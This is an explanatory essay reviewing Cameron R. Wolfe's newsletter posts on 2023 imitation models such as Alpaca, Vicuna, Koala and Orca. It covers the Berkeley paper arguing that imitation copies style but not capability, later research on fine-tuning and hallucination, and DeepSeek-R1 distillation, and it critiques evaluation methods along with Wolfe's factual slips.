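# Cameron R. Wolfe on imitation models and the "false promise" of copying proprietary language models

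## Wolfe's newsletter and the first imitation models

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers first pre-train it on an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which writes fluently but is as likely to continue a question with more questions as to answer it. To turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT, they fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In early 2023 the best assistants belonged to a few companies, and outsiders could reach them only through a website or a paid programming interface (an API). Imitation seemed to offer a way around this. A research group could put questions to a commercial assistant, save the answers, and fine-tune a freely available base model on them. The resulting model is called an imitation model, and the assistant it copies is called the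 teacher model. Language-model researchers actively debated that year how much of the teacher's ability an imitation model acquires, as opposed to its tone and layout.

Cameron R. Wolfe covered the argument in *Deep (Learning) Focus*, a newsletter that explains machine-learning papers to people who have not read them. Wolfe was then Director of AI at Rebuy, a commerce software company, and was finishing a doctorate on deep learning at Rice University. YesPress' online profile, *Cameron R. Wolfe*, lists Wolfe's current job as senior research scientist at Netflix. The newsletter now has more than 51,000 subscribers, by Wolfe's count.

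Wolfe's hopeful post, *Beyond LLaMA*, mentions Dolly 2.0, which the company Databricks released on 12 April 2023, so Wolfe finished the post no earlier than that. In May, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) argued that imitation models pick up ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. Wolfe took this argument into account in a post on imitation models, and wrote another on Orca, a model whose developers tried to do imitation properly by using longer answers that included explanations. Wolfe then covered the whole story in a three-part series, *The History of Open-Source LLMs*. Part One was out by 24 July 2023, when Wolfe advertised it in tweets that the blog New Savanna (2023) reproduced. The aggregator Best of AI (*The History of Open-Source LLMs*, 2023) dates Part Two to 31 July. Part Three, on imitation and alignment, followed.

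### How to make an imitation model

In Part Three, Wolfe's recipe is to collect dialogues from the teacher and then fine-tune on them with the ordinary language-modelling objective, the same one developers use in pre-training. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

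For imitation, the text that "really did come next" is whatever the teacher wrote. Call the prompt $x$, the teacher's answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and the parameters of the model in training $\theta$. The quantity to minimise for this one example is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which is the sum, over every token of the answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, given the prompt and the part of the answer before it. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing. A token it thought unlikely adds a lot. The developers add up this loss over tens of thousands of examples. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the teacher's answer is true, or to how the teacher arrived at it.

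Wolfe traces the approach to knowledge distillation, an older technique for training a small network with the help of a large one. In its original form distillation has access to something that an imitator usually lacks: the teacher's probabilities. If $q$ stands for those probabilities and $V$ for the vocabulary of all possible tokens, the simplest version of the distillation loss is

$$L_{\text{distil}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in V} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

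where $y_{<t}$ is shorthand for the answer so far. The difference is easiest to see with one word and some invented numbers. Someone asks for the capital of Tanzania, and the teacher gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.80, "Dar es Salaam" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. A student in the distillation set-up receives all of those figures, and its loss is lowest when it reproduces them. An imitator receives one word. Most of the time the word is "Dodoma", and the loss on that example is lowest when the student becomes certain of it. About one time in seven the word is "Dar es Salaam", with no sign that the teacher thought this the less likely answer. If the imitator asked the same question a thousand times, the frequencies would come close to the teacher's probabilities, and the two methods would nearly coincide. But the imitation datasets of 2023 mostly held a single answer to each prompt.

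### Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala

A good base model set off the rush. In late February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered it to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, as Wolfe recounts in *Beyond LLaMA*, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan.

Alpaca came first, on 13 March. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA model on instructions and answers generated by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. To produce this data, they adapted Self-Instruct, a method that Yizhong Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. Self-Instruct starts from a small set of tasks written by people, has a language model write similar tasks, filters out the poor ones and repeats.

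Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, reproduced the prompt the Stanford group used. It specifies twenty varied tasks in English, with as few repeated verbs as possible, nothing that needs pictures or sound, and answers of under 100 words. Below these rules, a script added three examples drawn at random from the 175 human-written tasks in the Self-Instruct seed set, such as explaining the idiom "black sheep" or writing a haiku on summer. The prompt ended with the number 4, and text-davinci-003 continued the list, writing both the tasks and their answers.

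This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and cost less than $100. Wolfe's figure of $600 is right. Wolfe also correctly notes that Alpaca inherited its teacher's short answers, although the 100-word limit in the prompt probably contributed to their length too.

To test Alpaca, five student authors compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, chance could shift Alpaca's share by about seven percentage points in either direction. The test questions also came from the Self-Instruct evaluation set, which resembles Alpaca's training data. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluation might be too small and narrow. They also reported that Alpaca often made things up, "even compared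 to text-davinci-003". In their example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

Vicuna followed on 30 March, built by a team from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, San Diego and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. According to the developers' announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, often several turns long. The developers computed the loss only on the chatbot's replies, so the model used the user's messages as context but wasn't trained to produce them. They also increased the length of text the model could take in from 512 tokens to 2,048. Training took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300 on discounted machines that the cloud provider could reclaim without waiting for the job to finish. It would have cost around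 $1,000 at the normal rate.

Koala, from Berkeley, appeared on 3 April. In Wolfe's account, its developers combined ShareGPT dialogues and the Alpaca data with several public datasets of human and machine answers, and spent less than $100 on six hours of training. Some of the public datasets include answers marked as bad, which the developers kept and labelled as bad in the text so that the model could learn from the contrast. They also trained a second version, Koala-distill, on the chatbot dialogues alone, and human raters preferred it to the full version, Koala-all. Wolfe found this "a bit counterintuitive", since Koala-distill had less data, and took it as evidence that a strong model's output is unusually good training material. He may be right, but raters who simply liked ChatGPT's style would probably have made the same choice.

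Wolfe later added a fourth model to the group, Nomic's GPT4All. In Part Three, Wolfe describes it as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned on more than 800,000 responses from GPT-3.5-turbo and compressed so that it runs on a laptop.

The optimism about imitation models had some evidence behind it. Within three weeks, three groups using different kinds of data and different judges (the authors, GPT-4, and outside raters) had each built a model that was rated close to the commercial model it imitated. The groups were not fully independent, since Vicuna's developers built on Alpaca's training code, but the agreement is still striking. All three share a weakness, though, because every comparison relied on a judge's overall impression of an answer rather than a test with an answer key.

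### Where the 92 percent came from

The most quoted number of the period belongs to Vicuna. LMSYS had doubts about the Self-Instruct test set, which recent chatbots answered so well that people could hardly tell them apart. So the team turned to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. They chose eight categories, among them role-play, estimation problems, coding and mathematics, and had GPT-4 write ten questions for each. They collected answers to the 80 questions from five chatbots. Then they showed GPT-4 Vicuna's answer next to a rival's and had it score both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Adding up the 80 scores gives these totals:

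| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna as a share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The 92 percent is 638 divided by 693, a ratio of total scores that doesn't show how a model did on each question. Suppose ChatGPT scores 9 on each of four questions, for a total of 36. One imitation model scores 8, 8, 8 and 9, slightly worse on three questions. Another scores 9, 9, 9 and 6, matching ChatGPT on three conversational questions but doing much worse on the mathematics question. Both total 33, or 92 percent of ChatGPT's score.

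Vicuna's total score ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which rival's answer it was compared with, so the scores are relative and do not measure a fixed quantity. Plain LLaMA, with no training as an assistant, earned 74 percent of Vicuna's total when the two were compared, so a score in the nineties is much closer to the baseline than it sounds. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55 percent of the questions and rated Vicuna's as good or better on the other 45 percent.

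The developers called the method "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote to their headline, and noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging code and mathematics. In *Beyond LLaMA*, Wolfe also writes that the approach "is not rigorous", though "relatively consistent", and that Alpaca's test was clearly limited in scope.

Wolfe's conclusions leave out these cautions. Wolfe ends the post by claiming that a few hundred dollars now buys a model as good as ChatGPT, "or at least something close", and that small models can sometimes match large ones if the data is good enough. The first claim depends heavily on that qualification, and an evaluation that isn't rigorous can't show how close the model is to ChatGPT.

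The price of a few hundred dollars covered only the last step, fine-tuning. By LMSYS's figures, pre-training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA took 135,000 processor-hours, while fine-tuning Vicuna took about 190. Meta had paid for the base model and OpenAI for the model being imitated, and ShareGPT's users had supplied Vicuna's data for free.

### Licences

Wolfe made clear that nobody could sell these models. LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its models' output to build competing models. Wolfe hoped for an openly licensed reproduction of LLaMA, but that would remove only the first obstacle. Vicuna's developers avoided the API by using conversations from ShareGPT, but they still listed OpenAI's terms among the conditions on their demo. The developers' description of Koala, on its Hugging Face page, restricts the model to academic research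 because of LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms.

Wolfe repeats those two reasons for Alpaca's ban on commercial use but omits a third, which is that Taori and colleagues had "not designed adequate safety measures". Although Alpaca had matched its teacher on ordinary requests, they later took its public demo offline, citing the hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters".

### The "no moat" memo and two slips

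If a few hundred dollars could copy any assistant, the companies that built the originals were under threat. An anonymous Google researcher warned colleagues of this in an internal memo, which leaked. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The researcher argued that cheap fine-tuning and small, well-chosen datasets were letting outsiders improve their models faster than Google could, and that customers would not pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good. The memo's timeline includes Alpaca, Vicuna, GPT4All and Koala as evidence, although the researcher calls Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect". Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the memo, but it circulated widely. In *We Have No Moat*, Zemlin (2025), the head of the Linux Foundation, argued that events had proved it right.

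Wolfe made two mistakes about this episode in Part Three, both of which make the imitation models look stronger than they were. Wolfe writes there that Vicuna kept 92 percent of GPT-4's quality, but the comparison was with ChatGPT, as Wolfe correctly wrote in the earlier post. GPT-4 generated the questions and graded the answers, and was not one of the five chatbots tested.

The other mistake is that Wolfe credits the Koala developers with a quotation about open models doing with $100 what Google struggles to do with $10 million. The quotation comes from the memo, which is missing from Wolfe's reference list. The memo's author wrote that open models were "pound-for-pound more capable", meaning more capable for their size, but Wolfe replaced "pound-for-pound" with an ellipsis. Without that phrase, the sentence means that open models are more capable than Google's overall. The memo's author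 did not believe this, and granted in the previous sentence that Google's models "still hold a slight edge in terms of quality".

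## The case that imitation copies style but not capability

In May 2023 Gudibande and colleagues, eight researchers at Berkeley, gave imitation models tests with answer keys, which the earlier comparisons had lacked, and got very different results. Seven of the eight had built Koala, so they had no obvious reason to want imitation to fail. One appendix to their paper even calls the model under test "Koala".

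### The experiment

The group distinguished two aims that people had been conflating. Broad imitation tries to copy the teacher model across everything it does, while local imitation tries to copy it on a single task.

For broad imitation, the researchers gathered public ChatGPT text into a dataset called ShareGPT-Mix. It held about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a research collection that pairs ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and 10,000 exchanges from two Discord servers where members could talk to ChatGPT bots. The prompts were varied, with the average prompt only 8% similar to its nearest neighbour by BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, compared with 61% in a well-known instruction dataset of about the same size. Few of them asked for facts, though. Of 50 ShareGPT queries the researchers sorted by hand, 31% asked for a piece of writing, 16% concerned code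 and 16% were general questions.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* uses Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, for local imitation. The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from it (one gives Zazu as the bird in *The Lion King*), repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them at random, and asked for similar pairs. This gave them 6,000 new pairs.

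They then fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They trained each model for one pass through the data and computed the loss only on ChatGPT's words. They used subsets of the broad data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to compare the benefit of more imitation data with that of a better base model.

### Raters against benchmarks

About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Three workers judged the answers to each prompt, and the majority view counted. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

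That figure counts draws in the imitation model's favour. Suppose raters prefer ChatGPT on 30 of 100 prompts, prefer the imitation model on 20, and call the other 50 a draw. The imitation model would score 70% despite losing more often than it won. Still, this was a good result for a cheaply fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, and the group write that it surprised them. GPT-4's judgments on the same prompts showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT somewhat more than the raters did.

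The ratings soon stopped rising as the group added data. The group also tested the models on three benchmarks: Natural Questions, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). As the broad imitation data grew, accuracy on these benchmarks stayed flat or fell below that of the original base model. Accuracy rose steadily with larger base models.

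Some of this disagreement arises because the raters never saw the kind of task that HumanEval tests. The group left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers can't reliably judge code. The lack of improvement on MMLU is harder to dismiss, since the group scored it by checking which answer letter the model assigned the highest probability, which leaves little room for length or tone to matter.

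The steady upward line for base models rests on only three points, and the lowest is GPT-2, an older model from a different developer. The group acknowledge that they use size as a stand-in for quality. Their data give stronger support to the general claim that a better base model helps than to any estimate of how much a given increase in size helps.

### Broad and local imitation compared

The clearest numbers come from the tasks on which the group tried both kinds of imitation. The original paper included Natural Questions, and the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added news summarization. For summarization, the local training data was ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages from a Reddit dataset. The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with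 a reference summary.

| Task and base model | Base model alone | Broad imitation | Local imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |
| News summaries, 7B | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 |
| News summaries, 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scores 11 points below ChatGPT. Local imitation closes 7 of those points with only 6,000 short examples, while broad imitation uses far more data and widens the gap to 16.

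It is tempting to read this as knowledge gained and knowledge lost, but I doubt either half.

 

A model scores a point on Natural Questions only when its answer exactly matches a reference answer, and the test prompt asks for one or two words. A model trained on ChatGPT's paragraphs could have learned the answer and still miss the point because its reply is too chatty. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a "tension" between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The gain can't owe much to new facts, because 6,000 trivia questions can't have supplied many of those in the test. More likely, they trained LLaMA to give short, direct answers using facts it had already learned.

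The summarisation results support the same conclusion. Broad imitation does help here, closing 3.4 points of a 12.6-point gap for the larger model and 6.6 of 17.8 for the smaller one, where it nearly equals local imitation. A summariser needs to know few facts because the article is in the prompt. It mainly needs to know what a summary looks like, which imitation teaches well. The group call these gains slight, which is fair for the larger model but less so for the smaller. They also kept a sentence from the 2023 version that reports no improvement from broad imitation on any benchmark they measured, which their new scores contradict.

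### What the imitation models did learn

To measure style, the group compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT doesn't match its own style perfectly, so they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first. The last column shows that comparison, which serves as a rough ceiling.

| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens of imitation data | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
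|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation model picks up the authoritative tone first, fully matching it at 20 million tokens, when it still uses lists only half as often as it should. By 150 million tokens, it is close to the ceiling on nearly every measure of style.

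The group's best example is a question about how the actor-critic method improves on an older one called REINFORCE. Both are used in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. ChatGPT's answer is mostly right. REINFORCE learns from the rewards of whole attempts, which vary a lot by luck. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes the learning signal less noisy. The imitation model's answer has the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing paragraph beginning "Overall". But its list includes the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic, and the rest of the list is no better. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could judge the answer by little except its layout.

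Gudibande and colleagues conclude that style misled their raters. This is plausible, but they infer it from the gap between ratings and benchmark scores. They don't report checking the 255 rated answers for errors, which would have shown how often a rater preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

### Why fine-tuning may add so little

Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning only teaches it to use that knowledge. They point to the difference in data size, since LLaMA's developers pre-trained it on roughly a trillion tokens or more, several thousand times the largest imitation set.

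*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* also warns, without testing the claim, that training on a better-informed model's answers may teach the student to guess. It cites several earlier versions of this argument, including Leo Gao's 2021 essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Gao worries that a model trained to copy someone who knows more will fill in the missing information with a guess, then act as confidently as if it had known.

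The loss function can train a student model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose ChatGPT knows where a minor painter was born and names the town, while the student's base model spreads its probability over fifty towns and "I'm not sure". Because ChatGPT's reply names a town, training lowers the probability of "I'm not sure". The student may not remember that town after one pass, but it learns to name a town when asked about the next obscure painter.

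A direct test came a year later. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and a large set of factual questions. They asked the model each question many times with different example prompts. If it never once gave the right answer, they labelled the fact Unknown. Then they built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and after each pass through the data they counted how many Known and Unknown examples the model had learned. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

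$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is the percentage of new questions answered correctly, $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. The model learns Known facts much faster, so if the training set is half Known and half Unknown, at some early point it might have learned 90% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. The formula then gives an accuracy of 39.8. If training continues until the model has learned every example, accuracy falls to 36.4, slightly below the formula's starting value.

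This supports the claim that fine-tuning mostly draws out existing knowledge. It also supports the warning about new facts, but only for long training. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, and the damage appeared only with much longer training. The Berkeley group made one pass through their data, so this effect probably doesn't explain their 5-point drop on Natural Questions, and the chatty-answer explanation looks better.

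Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage and looked for its cause. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model they used reached 93% on facts it had known before training, then lost about 15 points as it learned new ones. They tested whether the model was simply learning to answer without knowledge, in which case any unknown fact should cause the loss. They trained it on invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused errors about real cities like Milan, while the codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. The main cause therefore seems to be interference between similar items in the model's memory. This weakens the guessing explanation for lost facts, though it doesn't settle what a model does with questions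 it could never answer.

Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the answers a model is trained to give to unfamiliar examples shape how it later answers unfamiliar questions. Developers can use this to train a model to reply "I don't know". An imitator who copies ChatGPT's answers unchanged misses this opportunity. But guessing isn't unique to imitation models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that standard training and evaluation reward it in general.

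Kaplan and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a small repeat of the Berkeley study. They fine-tuned Qwen on 15,000 examples of imitation data from Alpaca. The share of its answers that an automatic judge preferred rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, while its accuracy on a set of held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. When they added a penalty for drifting from the model's own earlier output probabilities, the judge's preference rose to 52.3% and factual accuracy rose to 85.2%. Gudibande and colleagues had left open whether this kind of restraint could prevent the losses they saw. It appears that it can, at least in a small model, though preventing those losses falls far short of giving the model ChatGPT's knowledge.

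### Better base models, and a softer verdict

The Berkeley group concluded that people who want better open models should work on better base models instead of collecting more ChatGPT output. In response to the "no moat" memo, they argued that a company whose base model is far ahead has a real advantage, because imitators can't cheaply copy the capabilities it gained in pre-training. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's base model on private data is more vulnerable, since a rival with an equally good base model can copy the resulting behaviour.

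The advice was sound but of little use to a group with a few hundred dollars. In Part Two of the history series, Wolfe makes the same case and acknowledges the cost. The older open models OPT and BLOOM were pre-trained on 180 billion and 341 billion tokens, while their successors were pre-trained on a trillion or more. Only organisations with funding like Meta's or MosaicML's could pay for training at that scale.

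Gudibande and colleagues listed several ways they might be wrong. ChatGPT's pre-training data might have included the benchmark questions, which would inflate its scores and exaggerate the gap, but this wouldn't explain why imitation failed to improve LLaMA. The other reservations are more serious. The group tried only supervised fine-tuning, but the teacher could instead be used to judge the student's answers during reinforcement learning. They also used simple methods to collect their data, and more careful selection might work better.

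*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* changed more in tone than in findings between its 2023 and 2024 versions. The 2023 abstract concludes that "model imitation is a false promise". The 2024 ICLR version kept "false promise" in its title, but its abstract says imitation is useful for following instructions and avoiding toxic output, though it falls short of its full promise "in many ways". The ICLR abstract is firmer in saying that more imitation data alone would not close the capability gap, since the 2023 abstract said an "unwieldy amount of imitation data" might.

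### Wolfe's reading of the paper

Wolfe's *Imitation Models and the Open-Source LLM Revolution* conveys the paper's main argument well. It covers the style finding, the success of local imitation and the advice about base models, and explains that raters miss factual errors because checking facts takes time. Raschka took the same message from the paper in another machine learning newsletter, *LLM Tuning & Dataset Perspectives*. Wolfe now calls the early evaluations "somewhat cursory" and attributes the optimism about them to the research community, without mentioning that he had shared it in *Beyond LLaMA*.

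Some of Wolfe's details are inaccurate. Wolfe writes that raters judged the imitation model "better 70% of the time", but that figure includes draws. Wolfe also says, both here and in Part Three, that the broad dataset has about 130,000 examples. Gudibande and colleagues give no such total. Wolfe probably added up the sources as they were first collected, since 90,000 ShareGPT dialogues, 27,000 answers and 10,000 Discord exchanges make 127,000. After the group removed duplicates and non-English conversations, only about 50,000 of the ShareGPT dialogues remained, for a total near 87,000.

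Part Three credits Koala's developers with a line from the Google memo, apparently because Wolfe reused the passage without renumbering its citation. The same quotation appears in this post with reference number 9, which is the memo in this post's list but Koala in Part Three's.

Wolfe's next post, *Orca*, distorts the paper more seriously. Wolfe writes that the Berkeley group considered a large enough dataset too difficult to obtain, "indicating that imitation models are a dead end". The paper's argument is more cautious than that, although the language of its 2023 abstract invites the reading. Gudibande and colleagues call it "currently unclear" whether such a dataset is feasible or worth the effort, and they describe imitation as "highly effective" for someone who has a powerful base model and wants to avoid paying for human-written training data. Wolfe was more accurate in Part Three,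 which presents a bigger dataset and a better base model as two paths the group had left open. On that reading, a model that succeeded with millions of richer examples would not refute the Berkeley paper, because it would have much of what the group said earlier models lacked.

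## The case that richer training data transfers reasoning

Gudibande and colleagues trained their broad imitation models on about 87,000 examples and left open what far more and better data might do. In June 2023, Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model called Orca on six million examples. Wolfe had recently accepted that imitation models mostly copy style, but changed position again after Orca.

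### Wolfe's diagnosis

In the post on Orca, Wolfe blames the earlier failures mainly on data. Developers could pay people to write examples, which is slow and expensive. They could have a language model generate them, as in Self-Instruct, but the tasks tend to be simple and alike. Or they could collect conversations posted online, which lean towards creative writing and requests for information. Wolfe calls the resulting datasets small and "homogenous", though "homogenous" doesn't fit the Berkeley group's varied prompts very well.

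Wolfe also calls these examples "shallow", because they contain a prompt and a response but nothing about how the teacher got from one to the other. The remedy is to collect explanations and step-by-step reasoning too, in the hope that the student learns a method instead of memorising answers.

### How Orca's developers built the data

The developers started from the FLAN collection, a very large set of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Wolfe says they sampled five million prompts for ChatGPT to answer, then selected one million of those for GPT-4. Because of rate limits, gathering the answers took several weeks for each model.

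Along with each prompt they sent a system message, a standing instruction that tells a chat model how to behave. Theirs asked the teacher to explain its answer. In an invented example of the difference this makes, the prompt is "A film starts at 6:50 pm and lasts 95 minutes. When does it end?"

| | System message | Response in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pair | None | 8:25 pm. |
| Explained pair | Explain each step, then give the answer. | 95 minutes is one hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 6:50 is 7:50, and 35 minutes after that is 8:25. The film ends at 8:25 pm. |

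Fine-tuning on explained pairs is called explanation tuning. It uses the same loss as any other imitation model, but on different text. With the plain pair, the student has to learn to go straight from the question to "8:25". With the explained pair, it learns to predict "one hour and 35 minutes" from "95 minutes", then "7:50", and so on. Each prediction is easier, and the final answer follows from the steps already written.

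Explanation tuning could help by teaching the student something about how to solve problems, or simply by training it to write out the steps before answering. Writing out the steps is enough to improve many models' answers, and a user can often get a model to do it by adding "think step by step" to the prompt. In either case, training gives the teacher's wrong explanations as much weight as its right ones.

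The developers then fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ChatGPT's five million responses, followed by GPT-4's one million. GPT-4's explanations were longer and more intricate, and the developers wanted the small model to begin with easier material. Wolfe reports that this order had "a large and positive impact" but gives no figure. A fair test would compare Orca with a model trained on the same six million examples in shuffled order. Comparing it with a model trained only on GPT-4's million would not separate the effect of the order from that of the five million extra examples.

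### What Orca showed

With GPT-4 as the judge, Orca reached 95% of ChatGPT's quality and 85% of GPT-4's. These are the same kind of score as Vicuna's 92%, and this time Wolfe warns that they "could be misleading".

The better evidence comes from two benchmarks with answer keys. AGIEval uses questions from standardised exams, and BigBench-Hard uses reasoning tasks that earlier language models did badly on. In Wolfe's account, Orca came close to ChatGPT or beat it on nearly every topic in both benchmarks. It trailed ChatGPT on some exams and on long texts, and GPT-4 was ahead of both models almost everywhere. These models are now long out of date, but the result mattered in 2023 because a model can't earn marks on a multiple-choice exam by sounding confident.

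Wolfe concluded that imitation is valid after all and that "all we need is a bigger and better dataset". Wolfe is more careful in Part Three of the history series, writing that imitation "only works well under certain conditions" and requires both a large, comprehensive dataset and detailed explanations.

Orca doesn't show that both are required. It was trained on over 80 times as many examples as Vicuna, with prompts from FLAN instead of chat logs, GPT-4 as a second teacher, and explanations. Any of these differences could account for much of the improvement. Isolating the effect of the explanations would require training two models on the same prompts and the same teacher's answers, one with explanations and one without, and Wolfe describes no such comparison.

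Orca's results don't refute the Berkeley paper either. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that broadly matching ChatGPT from a weaker base model would take a dataset "far closer to the scale of pretraining". If Orca's responses averaged 300 tokens, which is a guess, its training set came to about 1.8 billion tokens, twelve times the size of the largest Berkeley set but less than a five-hundredth of LLaMA's pre-training data. Orca got further than the Berkeley group might have expected from that amount of data, but it didn't broadly match ChatGPT.

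The choice of FLAN probably helped Orca. Many of FLAN's tasks are short questions with definite answers, much like benchmark questions, and the Berkeley group had found that imitation works on tasks the training data covers well. Orca may be closer to local imitation on a very large number of tasks than to the broad imitation that failed.

### Distilling DeepSeek-R1

The next big test came from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one called R1 and a paper on how it was made. Wolfe explains both in *Demystifying Reasoning Models*.

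DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The right answers get $A = 1.73$ and the wrong ones $-0.58$, so the model shifts towards what it did in the four right answers. If all 16 are wrong, they all get $A = 0$ and the model learns nothing from that question. Unlike the imitation loss, this procedure depends on whether the answer is correct.

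DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Wolfe breaks these down into 600,000 reasoning traces, which DeepSeek had filtered for quality and correctness, and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. The scores below, from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), are percentages of problems solved in one attempt. AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

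| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Wolfe's claim that even the smallest distilled models outperform GPT-4o holds for mathematics, but the 1.5-billion-parameter student is 16 points behind GPT-4o on both science and programming. At the end of the post, Wolfe leaves open whether small students can match "the breadth of their teachers", and the smallest one clearly doesn't. On all four tests, the 32-billion-parameter student beats GPT-4o but trails R1.

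DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and that model scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled one. The formula above suggests one reason. A smaller model seldom finds the right answer to a hard problem, so it learns little from hard problems, whereas R1's traces show it complete solutions. But the distilled model, like Vicuna, was cheap only because someone had already paid to train its teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that going beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

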